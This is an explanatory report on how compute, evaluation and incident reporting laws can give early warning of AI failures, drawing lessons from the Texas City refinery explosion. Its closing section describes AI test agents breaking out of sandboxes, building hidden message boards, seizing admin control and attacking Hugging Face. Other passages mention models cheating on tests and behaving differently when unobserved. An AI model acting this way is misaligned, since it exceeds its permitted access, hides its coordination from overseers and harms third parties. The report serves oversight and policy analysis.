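# Capability and evaluation reports as early warning of AI failures

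## What makes a report a warning

Companies that build advanced AI models now report on them to governments and the public, partly by choice and partly because new laws require it. Most of these reports fall into three kinds. A compute report states how much computation went into making a model. An evaluation report gives test results, particularly on whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as attacking a computer network. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way the law treats as serious.

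Other industries have long relied on incident reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites aviation, health care, manufacturing and food safety, where records of past harm help people find causes and prevent repeat failures. But incident reports can only teach lessons after something has failed. If an AI catastrophe came without smaller failures before it, they would not warn of it, and any warning would have to come from reports of compute or test results. Those reports usually come sooner, though that alone does not make them better warnings.

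### One model, from plan to accident

Suppose a company plans a large language model, a program that learns from text to write, code and operate other software. Well before training starts, the company reserves computer chips and calculates the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations training will take, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute report can therefore exist before the model does, when not even the company knows in detail what the model will be able to do.

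Training then runs for weeks or months. Staff can test unfinished versions along the way and the finished one more thoroughly, and evaluation reports describe the results. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers might build a copy of a corporate network and ask the model to break in. If it succeeds, the testers learn about a possible harm without damage to any network outside the test.

The next stage is often internal deployment, in which the company's own engineers use the model before its public release, or without one. The model now works on real systems, so if it deletes an engineer's files, there may be an incident to report before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. Suppose the company then releases it, and six months later a copy running unattended shuts down a hospital's records system. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which somebody suffers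 harm, tangible or not, that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The hospital shutdown fits that description, unlike what happened on the testers' copied network.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between thresholds that determine which developers a rule covers, which lawmakers may set in FLOP, disclosure of testing before release, and reports of adverse events afterwards. It also argues that sound policy draws on prediction, simulation and adversarial testing as well as on observed harms. Test results do not always come before accidents. A developer can run new tests years after release, and an accident during internal deployment can happen before anyone has published a test result.

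### Leading and lagging, relative to what

Safety engineers distinguish leading indicators, which change before the harm they should predict, from lagging indicators, such as injury counts, which change only once harm has occurred. CEP (2016), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, calls leading indicators active and lagging indicators reactive. The hope is that such measurements will show a company that a critical system is deteriorating while there is still time to repair it.

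Calling an indicator leading or lagging means little without naming the harm. Suppose that during internal deployment a model issues a command that would wipe a customer database, but a permission setting blocks it. This is a near miss, an event that could have done damage but didn't. It is a lagging indicator of the training flaw that led the model to issue the command, and a leading indicator of the loss of the database if someone later loosens the permission setting. It is neither for an unrelated danger, such as a user getting the same model's help with a biological weapon.

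A precursor must be a smaller failure that comes before a larger one and shares its causes. Dates show which failure came first, but whether the two share causes is usually a matter of argument, and people get it wrong.

Lead time is the time between a warning reaching someone who can act on it and the harm it warns of. If testers discover in March that a model can disable hospital systems, the regulator hears of it in June, and the outage comes in September, the lead time is three months, counted from June rather than March. A measurement can fail to change before a harm occurs (a missed warning) or change when no harm was coming (a false alarm). False alarms are hard to count because a warning that someone heeds in time also ends without harm.

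### Texas City

The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City is a well-documented case of managers tracking the wrong metric. Investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without drawing any off. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed into the pipework, the pressure opened the relief valves, and fuel shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

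The Texas City refinery had been safe by the measure BP's managers cared about most. Its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the site's managers presented a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died at the site that year, but the injury rate leaves out deaths. The vice president responsible for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate was improving.

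Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, crushed hands and vehicle accidents, which a company can reduce with better ladders and seat-belt rules. Explosions come from corroded pipes, broken gauges and overfilled towers. Engineers call preventing the everyday injuries personal safety and preventing the explosions process safety. An injury count is a lagging indicator of personal safety and hardly an indicator of process safety at all. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had misread falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also cautioned against taking comfort from a long stretch without a process accident, which may mean only that people have stopped being afraid.

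Other numbers at the site were getting worse and could have served as a warning. Losses of containment, meaning leaks and spills, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In the five years before the explosion, operators had let the liquid rise above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. The disposal system that failed on the day of the explosion had been involved in eight earlier incidents, only two of which led to a safety investigation. In 2003, BP's staff listed the site's top 80 major accident risks but left out both the unit that later exploded and the drums that its relief valves emptied into. A separate environmental assessment had ranked those drums and the relief valve releases second among its concerns.

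So the injury rate produced a missed warning, while the leaks and the overfilled towers were precursors that managers either did not see or did not act on. This account calls for some caution, because investigators start from an explosion and search backwards, and a refinery with the same leaks but no explosion gets no investigation of this size. The Baker Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's refineries in the United States, but only Texas City had suffered this disaster. A single accident cannot establish how often such precursors end in catastrophe.

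### Hopkins's doubt

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) argues that BP's injury count failed at Texas City because it measured the wrong hazard, and that a leading indicator of the wrong hazard would have failed too. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude, as the Baker Panel and most accounts do, that BP should have relied on leading indicators instead of lagging ones. He points out that the panel's own most important proposal was a new lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

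He finds the same confusion in a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which uses three types of measurement and classifies them differently from page to page. His three types apply fairly well to AI, but they omit something AI developers often report, so the table below adds a last row for it.

| What one measures | At a refinery | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned evaluations finished before release |
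| Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail when tested | How often testers get past the model's safeguards |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail during operation | Safeguards that fail with real users |
| Size of the hazard | Tonnes of flammable liquid on site | Training compute; scores on dangerous-capability tests |

An alarm that fails a routine test might count as a leading indicator, because no accident has happened, or as a lagging one, because a layer of protection had already failed. Hopkins sees little point in deciding. He cares whether the events are frequent enough to form a rate. A single site may go many years without a death, so its death rate is useless as a guide, and its managers have to count something more common, such as leaks. Across a whole industry, deaths may be frequent enough to count. He advises counting failures as close to the disaster as possible,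 and going back to earlier events only as far as needed to find ones that are frequent enough. If coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, we shouldn't conclude that the mines had become safer.

Hopkins's argument is right about refineries but only partly right about AI. He asks how well an organisation manages safety over the years, with the same plant and the same hazards. Someone deciding whether a particular model should go on sale next month needs to know which signals come before which failures. A catastrophe that has never happened anywhere also has a count of zero, however widely one looks, so his rule pushes the search far upstream, past failures in use, to test results and perhaps to compute. Where smaller failures of the same kind are common, though, they are better evidence than earlier signals, and going further upstream loses accuracy for no reason.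 Hopkins adds that some precursors are too unusual to count. Before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, equipment became unusually cold on one occasion. No rate would have picked this up, but somebody should have taken it as a warning.

### Four tests

Readers can judge any report about an AI model as a warning by asking whether the signal comes early, whether it tracks the danger, whether it can be distorted, and whether its recipient can act on it.

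How early a warning needs to come depends on the remedy. On 15 March 2005, the Texas City site issued a business plan warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The explosion came eight days later. That might have been enough time to move the trailers the victims were working in and around, but not to replace the disposal system. With AI, a company can hold back a release on the day it gets a bad test result, but hospitals and power companies might need years to harden their networks against what a model can do.

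A signal tracks the danger if it rises when the risk rises and stays low when the risk is low. Judging this requires separating a model's capability, or what it can do, from its propensity, or what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a network but never do so unless asked. An accident in which the model acts unprompted requires both capability and propensity. Deliberate misuse requires the capability and a person who intends the misuse and can get around the safeguards. A capability score therefore measures hazard, meaning the potential for harm. Developers can test for propensity too, but they have to guess which situations would reveal a bad tendency. An incident in real use is evidence of both capability and propensity, though only for that model in that setting.

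Hopkins observes that once a number has consequences, people start to manage the number. Measures of safety work are especially easy to distort. A manager can train more people by shortening the course without feeling dishonest, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty. But removing the consequences can lead people to neglect the work being measured. At Texas City, completion of process safety tasks fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the manager in charge said the decline had followed BP's decision to drop the figure from its bonus formula. Fear can also distort the numbers. The same business plan that predicted a death listed as a risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

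The last test is whether the report reaches someone who can act on it. BP's reporting system combined the figures from its refineries before they reached senior managers, who no longer saw Texas City's separately. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had the power to inspect, but it chose its targets largely by injury rates. Its own process safety directive called for comprehensive planned inspections, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA carried out none at any oil refinery between 1995 and the explosion. It also had few inspectors with the training to use an accurate warning.

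A signal can arrive early and still do badly on the other tests, so "earlier" should not be taken to mean "more robust". A robust signal keeps tracking the danger when conditions change and when people have reasons to distort it. American law requires plants that hold large stocks of dangerous chemicals to file a risk plan with the Environmental Protection Agency. The unit that exploded held 1.5 million pounds of flammable material, against a threshold of 10,000 pounds. In its plan of 1 March 2005, BP gave as its worst case a release of toxic hydrogen fluoride that could injure people up to 25 miles away, an area with 550,000 residents. An official could learn from such a filing, years ahead, that a serious accident at Texas City was possible, but not that operators kept overfilling one tower. The record of past startups would have been much better evidence of the overfilling, but it built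 up later. Later signals are not necessarily robust either. Three of the eight earlier incidents with the disposal system did not appear in any BP database.

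## What AI developers must report, and when

A company training a very large AI model in December 2026 must report to the European Union and California, and from January it must also report to New York. US federal law requires almost no reporting specific to AI. A CNA explainer published on 16 September 2026 found no single federal law aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or a new capability before it causes concrete harm. Under older rules, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a developer that finds something alarming in a test, with no leak and no loss to anyone, may have no clear duty to make it public.

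Existing reporting duties begin at different points in a model's life, and when they begin largely determines how far in advance a report can warn of a failure.

### Before and during training

The United States briefly required AI developers to report on models trained with large amounts of computing power. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it.

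In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter any qualifying training run that was under way or planned for the next six months. Officials could have learned of a model months before its training began. After reporting, companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

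The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty at a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of the company knowing that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

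California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses training compute only to decide which companies it covers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists nothing the company must file at that point, and the reports it owes later need not state the training compute.

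California does not require developers to report when training ends either. The EU comes closest to such a requirement in its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set trigger points during a model's development, such as an amount of compute, and run lighter tests when the model reaches them. They send the findings to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, normally due when the model goes on the market.

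### Use inside the company

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months before having to publish a report on it. To cover this period, California requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

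These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and sets out in writing. If engineers give a model wide access to company systems the day after a summary is submitted, the state might not hear about it for three months, and by then the model could be on sale. The law also calls for written updates "as appropriate", but largely leaves their timing to the company.

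The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments took assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. Outsiders therefore can't see what those assessments found. They can still read the company's frontier AI framework, which explains how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight.

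### Release

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the longer technical document that developers often publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

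The report may appear on the same day as the model. People outside the company then have no time to prepare for harm caused by the first users, though the report may still help against dangers that take months to develop.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised that version because it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois has followed with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal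 bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

### After something goes wrong

SB 53 requires frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. According to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, the report to the Office must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports.

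The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

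Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm. If a criminal group copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though it could warn of later harm. Only the deception category requires no injury or damage, so on its face the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been reportable only if it fitted that category. The catastrophic threshold, however, was lowered during drafting. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it at more than 100 deaths, twice the final figure.

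Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, acknowledge that the high bar for reportable incidents lowers the burden on companies, but worry that governments will receive less information to help prevent future harm. The legislature's restraint helped SB 53 pass after a broader predecessor, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024.

The EU also defines a serious incident by its effects: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It counts the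 theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory could have to report a theft within five days even when California would not require a report. New York will require companies to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

What counts as an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, though deadlines attract attention because they are easy to compare. Shortening a deadline from 15 days to three gains 12 days of warning, while requiring developers to report the theft of a model when it happens, rather than after the first injury it leads to, could gain months.

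### Reporting a discovery

A federal bill would require AI developers to report some discoveries about their models even if no harm has occurred. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. Developers would have to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The term covers attempts by a model to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and capabilities that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also covers evidence that a model can, unprompted, automate AI research or greatly speed it up, if this could have serious implications for security. For example, if testers found on 1 March that a model could disable hospital systems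 across the country, the developer would have to tell the department by 8 March.

The deadline is harder to apply to a capability than to an accident. An accident happens on a particular day, but a model may improve at hacking over months of training. Its developer has to decide when the improvement "could pose serious risks", and can delay that decision by postponing the test that would settle it.

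Moran's bill covers more test results than California's SB 53, which leaves out any deception that a developer provokes in a test designed to elicit it. Moran's bill leaves out such behaviour only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act the same way in deployment. Developers would therefore have to report a test that revealed a real tendency. The bill also covers near misses, but only those where luck, a third party or a user's incompetence prevented serious harm. If the developer's own safeguards stopped the model, the near-miss clause does not apply. This spares the government reports of routine successes, but it also leaves the government without a count of how often only the last safeguard prevented harm. Hopkins would probably have wanted that count, having urged safety managers to look for failures common enough to measure as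 a rate.

The AI Incident Reporting Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page (2026). In November, Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to help write AI legislation.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, resembles SB 53 but would cover more incidents. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control would count as critical safety incidents even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that three of the four reporting triggers require no harm and that the deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in a June draft. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also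 report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use internally.

The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of 90 days on a final one.

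In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won control of both chambers from January in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the outline she released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not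 yet agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the two bills before they lapse in early January, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026 while the company was circulating it in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their most advanced models, disclose the findings and submit to periodic outside evaluation. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department of any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the same department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The evaluators' duty has limited value as early warning because it covers only "imminent"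 risks, so a capability that looked likely to become dangerous in a year would not trigger it.

Critics focused on what would happen after a warning. The Commerce Department could not stop a model without persuading a federal court to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, though he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on security and containment failures. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the clause overriding state laws, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

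The White House has preferred voluntary requests to legal requirements. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber capabilities followed in August. The administration has also opposed state reporting requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's senate leader that a bill requiring incident reports within 15 days was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate.

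| Instrument | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security, test results | Quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce | Ended January 2025; rule unfinished |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or will | Notice that the model qualifies | Two weeks | European Commission | In force |
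| EU Code of Practice | Release | Risk assessment and test results | Normally by release | AI Office | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | The incident and possible remedies | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| SB 53 | Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Every three months, or another schedule | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
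| SB 53 | Release | Transparency report | By release | Public | In force |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, grounds, short description | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if imminent | In force |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | Description of the incident | 72 hours | New York state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behaviour, capability or near miss | Detailed description | 7 days | Commerce | Not passed |
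| FRONTIER Act, July version | Critical safety incident | Incident report | 72 hours | Commerce | Not passed; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator finds imminent risk | The finding | 72 hours after assessment | Commerce | Draft; revision promised |

### A duty to disclose is not a duty to test

If the law requires developers to disclose test results but does not require them to run tests, those that test less will have less to disclose.

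Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the work. California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and then to follow it, but the state does not choose the tests. If a company commits in its framework to testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, skipping that test breaks the law. But a company can commit to less from the start, or revise its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

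SB 53 does not require an independent party to check developers' results. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. ARI argues that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards, including minimum safety measures, so that the rules can change as the industry learns.

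Moran's bill would let Commerce inspect records and issue subpoenas to find out whether a company had withheld a report, and fine it up to $2 million a day. These powers would help against a company that hid a result, but the bill would not require companies to look for such results. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having officials set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and giving verifiers access to unredacted records. Anthropic's draft would require testing but would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price if there is no licensing standard. A 2025 Senate bill is the most restrictive of the proposals. According to the unofficial copy at Congress.wiki, it would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless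 they complied with a Department of Energy evaluation programme.

### Who may see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The state can share incident reports with other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If there are only a few incidents in a year, combining them may hide the details that made each one informative. BP's senior managers had the same problem with Texas City, because its figures were combined into a company-wide total.

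There are good reasons to keep these reports secret. An attacker might learn which system to try from a report that a model can find flaws in a common hospital records system. Companies are also more likely to report early, while they are still unsure, if they do not expect the report to be used in a lawsuit. Moran's bill would give them much of that assurance. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the information to prevent harm, and anyone could still use independently obtained evidence to establish liability.

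Protecting developers by restricting how regulators use their reports can go too far. If a report disclosed a reckless practice, the restriction might stop officials from writing a rule against it unless they could find the evidence elsewhere or show that they were responding to a public safety risk.

The argument for sharing reports is that the office receiving them often cannot fix the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. A hospital can patch its systems and a rival developer can check whether its own model has the same flaw, but only if they see the report. Outside researchers also cannot spot mistakes in a confidential assessment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy while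 government bodies verify companies' claims. It concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Developers can report a dangerous capability without publishing the details. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) opens with a laboratory that finds a new dangerous capability and could announce it, tell the government in confidence or quietly patch the model before release. The paper proposes a voluntary national hub to collect reports of failures, security breaches and other hazards and share them with the federal government. A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities could build on this by receiving the details in confidence and sending each defender only what it needs. For example, a hospital could get the patch without the attack method, and other developers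 could learn which test to run.

Such a hub would depend on companies choosing to report, and those with the most worrying results might have the most reason not to. Moran's bill would make the reports compulsory and let Commerce share them across government. Commerce would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or under way, but the bill sets no deadline for warning hospitals.

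## What incident reports can show before a catastrophe

### How small failures give foresight

The aviation and nuclear power industries have few disasters to learn from, so they also study events that did little or no damage. Suppose crews at three airlines each report that a warning light failed during landing. Each airline might just replace the bulb. But investigators who see all three reports could find that the same faulty connector caused the failures. The manufacturer could then redesign it, and regulators could order every airline to fit the new part before a failed light contributes to a crash. Similarly, a valve that sticks during a test at one reactor can lead to repairs at every plant that uses the same type of valve.

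*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Such industries put effort into collecting reports. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the agency's systems picked up 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

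Incident reports can give foresight only if small failures are much more common than disasters and have the same causes. Small failures are certainly common in AI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. It is less certain that small failures and disasters share causes. A model that breaks into a server for a test answer and one that breaks into a power grid might both have learned in training that any method is acceptable if it gets results. But reports of cheating would not warn of deliberate misuse, which has a different cause.

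Somebody must also notice the small failures, report them and find their causes. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another aircraft, but a company running tens of thousands of AI agents may have nobody watching a given agent. Independent databases of AI incidents exist, but Wei and Heim say they often lack the information people need to learn from an event. Causes are also harder to find in a model than in a valve that an engineer can take apart, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

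Lastly, the system must stay much the same after the repair, or the lesson goes out of date. An airliner design flies for decades, but AI companies replace their models with more capable ones within months. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one copy exists in all of them. This gives AI an advantage, because a company can correct all the copies together, but it also means they can all fail together.

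### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous on any of them. If each task carries the same chance of failure, *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

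When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

Completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is weak evidence against a rare disaster. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tasks, yet a million tasks would include about 3,000. A company would need about three million clean trials to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its system fails less than once in a million tasks.

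Unreported failures weaken the bound. If only one failure in ten leads to a report, 1,000 tasks without a report are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. Repeating tasks can also weaken it. If the 1,000 trials are 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the model always does the same thing on the same task, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the model that produced the record. A model might try to break out of its test environment on one task in five but never have the skill to succeed, so it escapes in none of 1,000 trials. If its successor tries just as often and succeeds in one attempt out of 20, it escapes on 1 per cent of tasks, more than three times the bound calculated for the first model. That bound was correct, but a record of escapes could not show how the first model would behave with more skill. A record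 of attempts would have included about 200 near misses.

The bound also doesn't carry over from watched tasks to unwatched ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2 per cent of the tasks where nobody would notice and never on the rest. Only the rest can lead to a report, so the record stays clean however long it runs. A million clean trials would lower the bound to 0.0003 per cent, but only for tasks where somebody is watching. A model might behave this way strategically, waiting for an opportunity, but training that penalises only the failures graders catch could have the same result.

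### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a model running with software tools, either GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, or an unusually persistent research model that it did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but the agents could all install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network.

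In its August technical report, OpenAI dates the first sign to April, when agents wrote a file to Artifactory that did not belong there. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to get online. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.

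On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and investigators then discovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant.

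Agents were back online on 8 July. That evening one of them, stuck on an impossible task, began leaving messages as folder names in Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used this new message board by 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the research model.

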